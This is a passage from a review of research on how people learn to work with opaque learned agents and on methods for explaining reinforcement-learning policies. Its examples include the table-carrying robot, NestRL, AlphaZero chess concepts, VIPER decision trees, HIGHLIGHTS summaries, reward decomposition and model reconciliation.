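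A spoken reason might have helped, but the group's test of this was inconclusive. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) repeated the table task with 151 people and let some of the robots speak. When the robot only acted, 60% of people switched to the better position. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched, but the difference was not statistically significant. When it could give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone switched. Many people doubted the robot's claim to know best, and wording it more confidently did not significantly change the result. But the claim was only an assurance that did not mention the sensor or the door, so people had nothing to check. The experiment therefore shows that a command can change behaviour without conveying understanding,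 but not how people would have responded to the real reason.

Designers can also make the movement itself more informative. In the task used in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a robot arm clears away two bottles that stand side by side. If the arm reaches straight forward, an observer can't tell at first which bottle it is heading for. Swinging out to the left early on makes the goal clear almost at once, though the path is longer. This is an example of legible motion. According to Nikolaidis and colleagues, Dragan and Srinivasa modelled in 2013 how an observer infers a robot's goal from its movement, and wrote an algorithm that chooses the movement that makes the goal easiest to infer. Legible motion can replace a statement of what the robot is about to do, but not a reason, because the observer learns that the arm is heading for the left bottle but not that the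 right one is too heavy for it.

### Working out a partner during a simulated rescue

The table robot's designers gave it a model of people, but a robot can also adapt without one. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) paired 24 people with a simulated robot to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift and break large rocks, while the person could lift only small ones but could foresee which rocks would fall. The robot used reinforcement learning to choose among three ready-made strategies, and was penalised for taking time and for harming the victim. The partners couldn't talk. They played an easy level five times and a harder one three times.

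From recordings, notes and interviews, van Zoelen and colleagues identified 23 patterns of interaction. Five were stable ways of working, such as alternating between acting and waiting for the robot. The other 18 were sudden adaptations, often set off by a surprise or a discovery about the partner. They could sort 21 of the players by how they adapted over the whole session:

- Seven learned to steer the robot by waiting on top of a rock until it lifted or broke it.
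- Six learned that the robot might act if they held back for a while, and fitted their own moves around this.
- Eight did not adapt to the robot.

The seven who steered the robot had learned something specific and useful about their partner. Their robots also chose the strategies for large rocks more often, which suggests that the robots had learned too, although van Zoelen and colleagues did not test this difference statistically. Most of what these players knew about falling rocks was common sense they had brought with them.

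Eight players, more than a third of the group, did not adapt after eight runs, so a designer can't assume that observation will work for everyone. They did not adapt even though the robot's behaviour was unusually easy to study, because its algorithm made it try the three strategies one after another in the first three runs, and even though all the players had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The study doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped them, since nobody received one.

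Successful habits did not always last, either. Van Zoelen's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, reviews this study and two others with physical robots, and reports that the person or the robot often departed from a way of working that had emerged between them. Van Zoelen suggests this may be partly because the partners had no way to communicate about these habits. If so, observing behaviour may be enough for partners to co-adapt, but not to maintain the habits they develop.

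### Training the agent to adapt instead of explaining it

Biswas and colleagues' method, NestRL, trains an agent with partners that adapt, but leaves the agent as opaque as before. The researchers used a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each needing one ingredient from each player. The players can't talk, so they have to settle on a recipe by watching each other.

Biswas and colleagues train agents in three levels. The first level consists of simple hand-designed agents with fixed behaviour, which serve as partners for training the second-level agents. Since a second-level agent doesn't know at first which recipe its partner will make, it learns to wait and watch, and in 85.5% of episodes it commits to a recipe after its partner does. The researchers then freeze the second-level agents and use them as partners to train the final agent, which learns to go first because its partners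 tend to wait.

Freezing the partners prevents the two sides from developing private signals together. Agents that learned at the same time as their partners delivered a dish in every episode with those partners but in 18.75% of episodes with new ones. The final NestRL agent's success rate fell by only 13.5 percentage points with new partners.

In a harder version, where some partners can make only certain recipes, the agent learns to pick up an ingredient and hold it, in effect testing whether its partner can use it. A partner that can use the ingredient picks up one of its own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for a partner that can't. After a wrong guess, the agent switches 61% of the time to something its partner can use, though only 21% of those episodes end in success.

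Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE, an earlier agent that also tries to identify what kind of partner it has. The pairs delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five episodes of a round, results improved with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. Players also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.4 out of 7, against 2.6 for PACE). The training method probably matters more than the network design, because PACE and four other designs also did better with adaptive simulated partners when Biswas and colleagues trained them the same way.

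The improvement within a round could come from the agent adjusting to the person, the person adjusting to the agent, or both. The study did not test what players understood about their partner, and they may have needed to understand very little. When an agent picks up a carrot early on, the person can see which recipe it is making, and knowing why it chose that recipe wouldn't change what the person should do next. Knowing about the table robot's sensor, however, would have given a person a reason to turn the table the other way.

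### Studying game engines

Chess players have trained for years with engines that are far stronger than they are and give no reasons for their moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, say that engines are key to how players prepare. AlphaZero, which learned chess through self-play, gave people new ideas to study. Analysts went through its games by hand and identified habits such as advancing the pawns near the edges of the board. In Go, commentators still discuss move 37 from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which surprised both them and Lee.

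Games suit this kind of learning well. A player can set up the same position repeatedly, and a bad move in practice has no lasting consequences. They can also try the move they would have preferred and see how the engine replies. The reply often shows why that move is worse, for example by trapping a bishop or exploiting a weak pawn. The player is learning about chess, so they don't need to know how the engine's neural network works. With the table robot, the missing fact was about the robot itself, so getting better at carrying tables would not have revealed it.

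Players can copy a habit from an engine without understanding when to use it. To test their understanding, researchers have to give them positions they have not seen before, as Schut and colleagues did with four grandmasters.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues wanted to teach ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked, so they first had to find some. For any position, AlphaZero's network computes a long list of numbers, z, inside its layers. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, such that the weighted sum v·z is higher when the concept is present. They searched for concepts in four steps:

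1. **Choose positions.** They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in training.
2. **Compare plans.** AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations before it moves. For each position, they looked for the v with the smallest total weight that scored the chosen continuation at least as high as the rejected ones at every step: minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
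3. **Check that the concept can be taught.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. They compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. **Check that it is new.** They tried to reconstruct v from the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games, and then from its activity on positions from human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

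The last step tests novelty only indirectly, because it measures how the network represents human games, not what grandmasters know. The players did describe some of the moves as new or unnatural.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

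| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle illustrating it, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that leaves a weakness near the enemy king, then retreats the bishop to the square where most players would have put it immediately. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of these puzzles before studying the concept, but failed to find its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

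The numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier. More importantly, no grandmaster studied ordinary AlphaZero positions for comparison, so general practice with the engine could account for some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues made this comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero but not with the grandmasters.

The scoring also makes it hard to distinguish learning about the task from learning about the partner. A grandmaster could score higher by understanding chess better or by getting better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. AlphaZero is so strong that both usually lead to the same move, but a player who guesses its move may not choose it. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles and then played a different one, and they may have recognised its style without being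 convinced by it.

Nobody put the concepts into words for the players, so the study is evidence that people can learn from an opaque agent without a verbal explanation. But the players saw more than ordinary behaviour, because the researchers had to look inside the network to choose the positions, and the players could read the continuations that AlphaZero had considered. They were also among the best players in the world, with years of practice at extracting an idea from a few examples, so a club player might need someone to state the idea.

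### When watching is enough

Observing a partner's behaviour is enough, without an explanation, when the behaviour is visible and repeated, misjudging it would do little harm, and it can be used to distinguish between possible causes. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, and an explanation is not always the best remedy.

| Condition | Question for the designer | Example of failure | Remedy to consider first |
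|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Will the person see enough similar cases before the agent changes? | A diagnostic system that developers retrain often | Less frequent updates |
| Visible | Can the person see what the agent does and what happens next? | The desert robot that scientists could not watch | A status display |
| Cheap to get wrong | Can the person afford the mistakes they will learn from? | An assistant in a power-grid control room | Practice in a simulator |
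| Tells rival causes apart | Would the agent act differently if its reason were different? | The robot that turned the table to face the door | A staged situation in which the causes lead to different actions |

The last condition matters only if the person would act differently depending on the cause. When it does, it also determines how many observations the person needs. Suppose two causes are equally likely and the person wants to be 95% sure which is right. If each new observation is three times as likely under the true cause, they need three observations. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, they need 31, and if it is equally likely under both, they will never find out by watching. A designer should check this condition first, because more practice can't make up for failing to meet it. If staging a situation that reveals the cause would be too slow or dangerous, the agent has to supply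 the reason some other way.

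## Choosing a method for explaining a learned policy

When people can't learn what they need by watching an agent, the designer has to decide what kind of explanation to add. Someone about to cross a warehouse robot's path needs to know which way it will turn. Someone assigning it aisles needs to know how it behaves in general, and someone correcting its route needs to know why it chose that route over a shorter one. An explanation that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, which showed that the learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation.

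The choice also depends on how much access the designer has to the agent. Some methods need only recordings of the agent's behavior. Others need its action values, which are its estimates of how much reward each available action will eventually bring. A few work only if the designer builds them into the agent before training.

### What will it do next?

One way to make an agent's next move readable is to have it decide in units that people already have names for. Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, trained an agent of this kind, HA², for Overcooked-AI. It has a hierarchical policy made up of two neural networks. A "manager" picks a subtask, such as putting an onion in the pot, and a "worker" picks the movements that carry it out. They built it in three steps:

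1. **List the subtasks.** Players pick up, place and serve things with a single "interact" action. The researchers listed the possible results of this action and added an "unknown" option, which made twelve subtasks in all.
2. **Train the worker.** Each practice episode sets one subtask and marks the places where the worker could complete it. The worker gains a point for completing that subtask and loses one otherwise.
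3. **Train the manager.** At every time step, the manager picks one of the subtasks that are possible at that moment, and the worker makes the next move towards it. The manager's reward is the team's usual 20 points per soup.

A designer can then show the person the manager's choice. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) turned these choices into status explanations, short statements of what the agent is doing or about to do. A typical one is "I'm going to" followed by the name of the subtask. The statement reports the same choice that directs the worker, so nobody has to reconstruct that choice afterwards.

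The division between manager and worker also discourages some private conventions. An agent that controls every movement may learn, for example, to hold back an onion until its partner stands in a certain spot and faces a certain way. In HA², the partner's behaviour doesn't affect the worker's reward, and the manager can't control the worker's movements, so neither can easily learn such a convention.

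The main drawback is that a person has to write the list of subtasks and alter the game so that each network can practise separately. *HDDLGym* (2025), which describes a tool for writing task hierarchies in a formal planning language, calls this work "not trivial" for domains with complicated rules and recommends starting from the goal and working down to single actions. Twelve subtasks cover a kitchen in which players can only carry and place things, but a disaster response would need a far longer list, which would still miss some of what rescuers do.

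A status explanation can also become false a moment after the person reads it. The manager chooses a subtask at every time step, and Fernandes and Sardinha found that it often switched even while the work was going smoothly. They point out that it reacts to the current situation and has no plan to commit to. A designer could make the manager keep each subtask until the worker finishes it, but Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that choosing at every step gave better results for the computing time they had. The explanation also leaves out why the manager chose the subtask, because the manager is an opaque network.

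When designers can't rebuild the agent, they can train a second network to predict it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, did this for two opaque Overcooked-AI agents:

1. **Record the agent.** They paired it with a copy of itself and with other trained agents at three levels of skill, and collected about 496,000 time steps of play.
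2. **Train the predictor.** A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes in the last ten time steps and predicts the agent's next three actions. Training raises the probability that it gives to the actions the agent actually took.
3. **Display the predictions.** During play, arrows and icons on the kitchen floor show where the agent will probably go and what it will do there.

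Wang and colleagues tested the predictor with 87 people in five kitchens. Each person played with an agent trained by self-play and with a more cooperative one trained with varied partners. One group saw the real predictions, a second saw random ones, and a third saw none. Compared with no predictions, the real ones raised scores in four of the five kitchens. Random predictions did not raise scores, so the arrows alone can't explain the improvement. People who saw the real predictions also said they could predict their partner better, but their ratings of how efficient the cooperation was weren't significantly higher than those of people without predictions.

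The predictor's accuracy varied a good deal. These are the percentages of single actions that it got right:

| | Coordination Ring | Double Rings | Double Counters | Matrix | Clear Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent, with AI partners | 79 | 71 | 74 | 76 | 73 |
| Self-play agent, with people | 82 | 62 | 66 | 60 | 78 |
| Cooperative agent, with AI partners | 90 | 88 | 85 | 77 | 91 |
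| Cooperative agent, with people | 87 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 83 |

Clear Division is the kitchen where predictions didn't help, even though they were fairly accurate. Most teams had one player fill the pots while the other served, so their paths hardly crossed and knowing the agent's next move gave a player no reason to act differently. Predictions did help in the Matrix kitchen, where several ways of dividing the work made sense, even though only 60% of the predictions for the self-play agent were right. A designer should therefore ask what the person would do with a prediction before trying to make it more accurate.

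The predictor learned from games between AI agents, so it is least reliable when a person does something those agents never did. People may not notice when its predictions are wrong. The group with random predictions did not know they were random, and tended to rate their satisfaction with the predictor at 3 or 4 out of 7. The predictions also cover only three actions, or 0.6 seconds at the game's five steps per second, which is long enough to avoid a collision but too short to agree on who fetches the dishes. A subtask's name describes a goal further ahead, if the agent sticks to it. Finally, the predictor describes one version of one agent, so updating the agent would make both the predictor and the person's mental model out of date.

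Some newer agents may not need a separate predictor. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes an Overcooked-AI agent that researchers can query for the next state of the kitchen, given the action it has just chosen. They use the positions in this predicted state to infer what the agent expects its partner to do. They used these inferences to test whether the agent models its partner. A designer could also show them to the human partner, who would then see when the agent was relying on a move they didn't intend to make.

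### What rule does it follow?

A person who wants the rule itself, including for situations that haven't come up yet, needs a policy they can read. Training a decision tree directly by trial and error is difficult, so researchers usually train a neural network first and then fit a tree to it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a popular method for this, VIPER. It needs the trained network, its action values and a simulator:

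1. Let the network play, and record each situation together with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a new sample from these records in which situations where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
3. Fit a tree to the sample with a standard algorithm, which repeatedly splits the situations by asking whether some quantity is above or below a threshold.
4. Let the tree play. Record the situations it reaches, along with the action that the network would have chosen in each, and add them to the earlier records.
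5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is there because a tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and these lead to situations that the network's own games never included. In step 2, the weight of a situation s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a, V(s) is the value of carrying on with the network's policy, and the minimum is over all the actions. Suppose that in the video game Pong, the ball is about to pass the paddle. Moving up has a value of 1 and the other actions have a value of −1, so the weight is 2. When the ball is at the far end of the screen, the values might be 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57, for a weight of 0.03. The first situation is then about 67 times as likely to appear in the sample.

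The weighting makes the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAGGER, an older method that treats all mistakes alike, by finding the smallest tree from each method that reached a given score in Pong. Scores run from −21 to 21, and the original network always scored 21.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

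Even 769 nodes are far too many to take in. If each question has two answers, a tree of that size contains 385 separate paths to an action. A person could still check a single decision by following about nine questions, if the tree were evenly balanced. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a computer can always list the conditions behind an action, but people can't work through a deep tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance, so some of those nodes may be unnecessary.

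A tree also explains a policy only if people can understand its inputs. The Pong tree uses quantities such as the ball's position and the paddle's speed, which Bastani and colleagues extracted from the screen beforehand. A tree that split on the brightness of individual pixels would be just as faithful to the policy, but people couldn't use it to understand how the agent plays.

One advantage of trees is that software can prove things about them. Bastani and colleagues fitted a 31-node tree to a network that played a simplified Pong against a wall, and the tree matched the network's perfect score. A program that checks logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wobbles and may miss the ball. They repaired the tree, and the program proved that the new version never loses. Such a check can show someone teaching the agent a gap that practice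 had not revealed.

### How does it behave in general?

A new partner may want an overview of an agent's habits before working with it. A policy summary provides one as a short set of clips, and the main difficulty is choosing them, since most of what an agent does is routine. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Dan and Ofra Amir (2018), looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out how it works:

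1. Run the agent in a simulator, and calculate the importance of each situation from the action values.
2. If the situation is more important than the least important one in the summary, put it in that one's place.
3. Save the moments just before and after it as well, so that the person sees a clip.

Importance is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

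Suppose a warehouse robot has three options, with the following invented action values. In the first situation, a ladder is straight ahead. In the second, the robot is at a junction and the part it needs is down the left aisle.

| Situation | Forward | Left | Right | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder ahead | −20 | 8 | 7 | 28 | 1 |
| Junction | 2 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

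HIGHLIGHTS would choose the ladder, because hitting it would be so harmful. But the clip would show only that the robot doesn't drive into ladders, which its partner probably assumed. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a later version of the formula, which subtracts the value of the second-best action. This version would choose the junction, where the robot has a clear preference that the partner might not have guessed.

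A summary can also fill up with near-identical clips, so a variant of the algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

The method takes little computation once the action values exist, and it can help people compare agents. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts the original experiment, in which people watched highlights of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training and correctly judged which were better. Predicting an agent's moves is harder than ranking agents. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), people saw examples of an agent's moves on a grid and predicted others. Some worked out a goal, such as reaching the nearest blue square, while others copied the move from the closest example. Two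 people can therefore watch the same summary and expect different behaviour in a new situation.

A more serious weakness is that the importance score comes from the agent's own estimates. If the robot has never learned that wet floors are slippery, it will give similar values to every action near a spill, so the spill won't appear in the summary. The clips then leave out the gap in the robot's knowledge that its partner most needs to know about. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2022 remedy that uses a separate exploring policy to reach situations the agent didn't meet in training, then records what the agent does there.

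After an agent is updated, a list of changes is more useful to its partner than a general overview. *I Don't Think So* builds its summaries from situations in which two agents choose different actions. Comparing an agent's old and new versions this way would show the partner which behavior has changed without repeating the rest.

### Why this and not that?

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if one thing had been different. It may describe a change in the situation that would have led the agent to act differently, as in "the robot would have taken the short route if the aisle had been half a metre wider". It may instead show what would have followed if the agent had taken a different action and continued from there.

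For a decision tree, a program can find exactly the smallest change in the situation that would lead to a different action. For each endpoint of the tree that gives a different action, it calculates how far the current situation is from meeting that endpoint's conditions, then keeps the nearest. Bastani and colleagues used this calculation to measure how easily small disturbances could change the tree's action in Pong. It took just under three seconds for each of five situations. A similar exact search on a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the other after an hour.

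The nearest change is not always helpful. The person can't widen the aisle, and may learn more from a slightly larger change that they could make, such as moving a trolley. Several changes may also be equally near, and each would suggest a different reason. There is still little evidence on how counterfactuals affect co-learning. *Toward enriched Cognitive Learning with XAI* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) proposes a game in which people choose plants to feed an alien and regularly see a diet that would have made it healthier. The paper describes the tool and a study in progress, but gives no results.

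Reward decomposition explains a choice by showing what the agent expects to gain and lose from each option. The designer splits the reward into parts with names, such as speed and safety, before training. The network then learns a separate action value for each part, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

To compare two actions, a program subtracts the values part by part. Suppose the warehouse robot went round by the long aisle when its partner expected it to go straight ahead:

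| Part of the reward | Long aisle | Straight ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering on time | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Keeping clear of people | −1 | −9 | +8 |
| Saving battery | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Collecting a second part on the way | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **3** | **+5** |

With dozens of parts, the full list would be tiring to read. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation, which gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 5, and keeping clear of people outweighs them on its own, so the explanation can leave out the second part the robot collected.

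These bars can reveal priorities that are hard to see in the reward itself. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a Pacman agent that earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost. The agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, even though someone reading the point values would expect it to hunt ghosts.

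Septon and colleagues also asked people to work out the priorities of several simulated drivers and Pacman agents. Only some participants saw reward bars, and the situations shown were either chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or ones that came up frequently. The bars helped more than the choice of situations did. HIGHLIGHTS helped with Pacman, and adding it to the bars was useful when an agent's preferences differed only slightly.

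The bars show what the agent expects but not why. If the robot wrongly predicts a crowd in the short aisle, the safety bar will reflect that mistake. The explanation also covers only the parts of the reward that the designer thought to name. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a network that learns to split the reward by itself, but the researchers then had to work out what the parts meant. In a submarine game, one part seemed to be about refilling oxygen and the other about shooting sharks.

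Model reconciliation starts from the person's beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that a robot's plan puzzles people when it is the best plan under the robot's model of the task but not under theirs. The explanation should therefore be the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the robot's plan look best.

Their example is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may fall over. To carry a block to another place, it plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put down the block. A person who doesn't know about the risk sees no point in tucking. The program looks for a correction as follows:

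1. Write both models as lists of facts about what each action requires and what it changes.
2. Starting from the person's list, try the possible corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. Every correction has to agree with the robot's list.
3. After each attempt, compute the best plan for the corrected list.
4. Stop when no plan is better than the robot's, and tell the person the corrections made so far.

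For Fetch, the only correction the person needs is that moving requires a tucked arm. But a short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later hear that the robot must also crouch before moving, they will expect a separate crouching step, because nobody told them that tucking the arm also lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Here it consists of two facts, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking includes one.

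In two of the three standard planning problems tested, the robot's corrections needed to mention only one to three of ten differences between the models. Finding those differences was slow because each attempt requires a new plan and ten differences allow 1,024 combinations. In the hardest of four block-stacking tasks, the search took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven and 6,850 (nearly two hours) with ten.

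The method could have given people in the table-carrying experiment the one fact they needed about the robot's forward sensor. But it assumes that the program knows what the person believes, and that the person can work out the best plan from a list of facts. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the first assumption. The robot offers an explanation, the person responds, and the robot uses the response to improve its estimate of what the person believes before it tries again. This is similar to how people explain things to each other, but it takes more of the person's time.

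Another obstacle is that a policy network trained by trial and error contains no list of what each action requires. Someone has to write or learn a separate model of the task, and the explanation will be faithful only if that model matches what the network does. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that avoids part of this problem by correcting only the person's understanding of what earns reward in a shared task.

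### Whether to build in the explanation or add it afterwards

Hierarchical policies and reward decomposition are part of the agent, while an action predictor is a post-hoc explanation. Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations are good enough when mistakes are dangerous. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) reports that some authors accept only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because many post-hoc explanations of neural networks are hard to validate and some fail basic sanity checks. But neural networks do well on the images, sound and sensor data that soldiers, doctors and self-driving cars depend on, where people struggle to define useful features by hand.

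Saliency maps highlight the parts of a scene that most affect a network's output. Critics worry about using them as explanations, although they look convincing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used the maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. After testing three types of map on Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pacman agent's moves equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most later work still used the maps for exploration, and develops them as a measuring tool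 for researchers.

This criticism applies less to action predictors, because each prediction proves right or wrong within a second and a designer can measure the error rate, as Wang and colleagues did. Whether an explanation is post-hoc matters less than whether someone can check it against what the agent does.

The usual argument against interpretable policies is that they perform worse. The evidence for this is mixed:

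| Agent with a built-in explanation | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3-node tree that balances a pole on a cart | The network it imitates | Both perfect |
| 769-node tree that plays Pong | The network it imitates | Both perfect |
| 9,757-node tree that controls a simulated running robot | The network it imitates | 4% less reward |
| HA², with unfamiliar AI partners | Opaque agents trained with the same kinds of partners | 18% and 48% higher scores |
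| Pacman agent with a decomposed reward | The same method without decomposition | Higher scores |

Structure can therefore be built in without reducing performance, and sometimes improves it. HA² also handled change far better. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues swapped two tiles in each kitchen and paired each agent with a copy of itself, the two versions of HA² averaged 112 and 127 points, while the opaque agents averaged 11 and 9.

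But these comparisons make interpretable policies look better than they are, because such policies often require extra human labour or lose readability, and scores don't measure either. The Pong tree matches the network only at a size that nobody can read, and the smallest tree in the comparison, with 31 nodes, just draws. HA² is readable only at the level of subtasks. In both cases, people did some of the work beforehand by choosing the inputs or writing the list of subtasks.

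A decision tree fitted to a network is an interpretable policy if it controls the agent, but a post-hoc explanation, which may be wrong, if the network stays in control and the tree is only displayed. VIPER makes this risk worse for teamwork because it gives little weight to situations in which every option is about equally good. For example, passing a colleague on the left or the right often makes little difference to a robot's expected reward, but the colleague needs to know which it will do. A designer who shows a fitted tree to a partner should measure how often it agrees with the network in those situations, not only how well it scores.

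Either kind of explanation can mislead when the agent encounters something unlike its training data. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a system that identifies military vehicles and encounters a new camouflage pattern. Its explanation may be meaningless because the network has learned nothing relevant. They recommend also showing an estimate of how unfamiliar the input is. The same estimate would suit an action predictor, which is least reliable when the person plays unusually.

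It makes sense to use a small decision tree as the policy if people can name the relevant inputs and the tree performs well enough. A predictor with a known error rate is more realistic when the agent works from raw images or comes from another company.

Recent work has made these methods more practical, but the main limits on scale remain. One trained version of HA² can play all five standard kitchens, yet each new kind of task still needs its own list of subtasks. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes comparing the readability of trees and similar policies without costly user studies, by measuring the time and memory a computer needs to work out an action. This makes large comparisons possible, but a rule that a computer can run quickly may still be hard for a rescue worker to remember. *From Actions to Words* turns policy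 summaries into text so that people don't have to watch clips, but the text may not be faithful.

| The person's question | Method | What the designer needs | What the person gets | Failure to check for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will it do next? | Hierarchical policy | A list of subtasks, and an agent trained to use it | The name of the current subtask | The agent drops the subtask a moment later |
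| What will it do next, if nobody can rebuild the agent? | Action predictor | Recordings of the agent at work | The next few actions | Predictions fail when the person does something new |
| What rule does it follow? | Decision tree | Inputs with names, a trained network and its action values | If-then rules | The tree is too big to read, or differs from the network in control |
| How does it behave in general? | Policy summary | Action values and a simulator | Clips of important moments | The clips omit dangers that the agent hasn't learned |
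| What would have changed its choice? | Counterfactual | A way to run the policy on altered situations | The nearest change that leads to a different action | The change is unrealistic, or one of many |
| Why this action and not that one? | Reward decomposition | A reward split into named parts before training | The expected gains and losses of each action | The real reason has no named part |
| Why this plan and not the one I expected? | Model reconciliation | Written models of the task as the agent and the person see it | The smallest correction to the person's beliefs | The program is wrong about what the person believes |

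## Delivering explanations while people and agents are acting

During a live task, people pay for each explanation with attention they would otherwise give to the work. As a rough rule, a message saves time on average if

p × s > t

where t is the time the person takes to absorb it, p is the chance that it leads them to a better decision, and s is the time that decision saves. Suppose reading a robot's message takes one second and avoiding a collision saves four. A newcomer who avoids a collision thanks to 40% of the messages gains 0.6 seconds per message. An experienced partner who already anticipates most of the robot's moves, and needs only 10% of the messages, loses 0.6 seconds each time. The rule leaves out whatever the person learns for later, which might justify a loss in the first few rounds.

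### What people learn from a live display

Situation awareness is a person's current grasp of what is happening around them. Researchers usually divide it into three levels, following a 1988 definition by Mica Endsley that appears in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022):

1. **Perception.** The person notices that the robot is in aisle four with an empty basket.
2. **Comprehension.** They understand that it is there because a shelf is running low.
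3. **Projection.** They expect it to come back the same way in a minute.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) sorts an agent's messages into the same levels. An error alert shows the agent's current state, a driving assistant's comment about bad weather gives its reasoning, and a path that a cleaning robot projects onto the floor shows where it will go next. But a message designed for one level may help at another or not at all, so researchers have to test what people understand from it.

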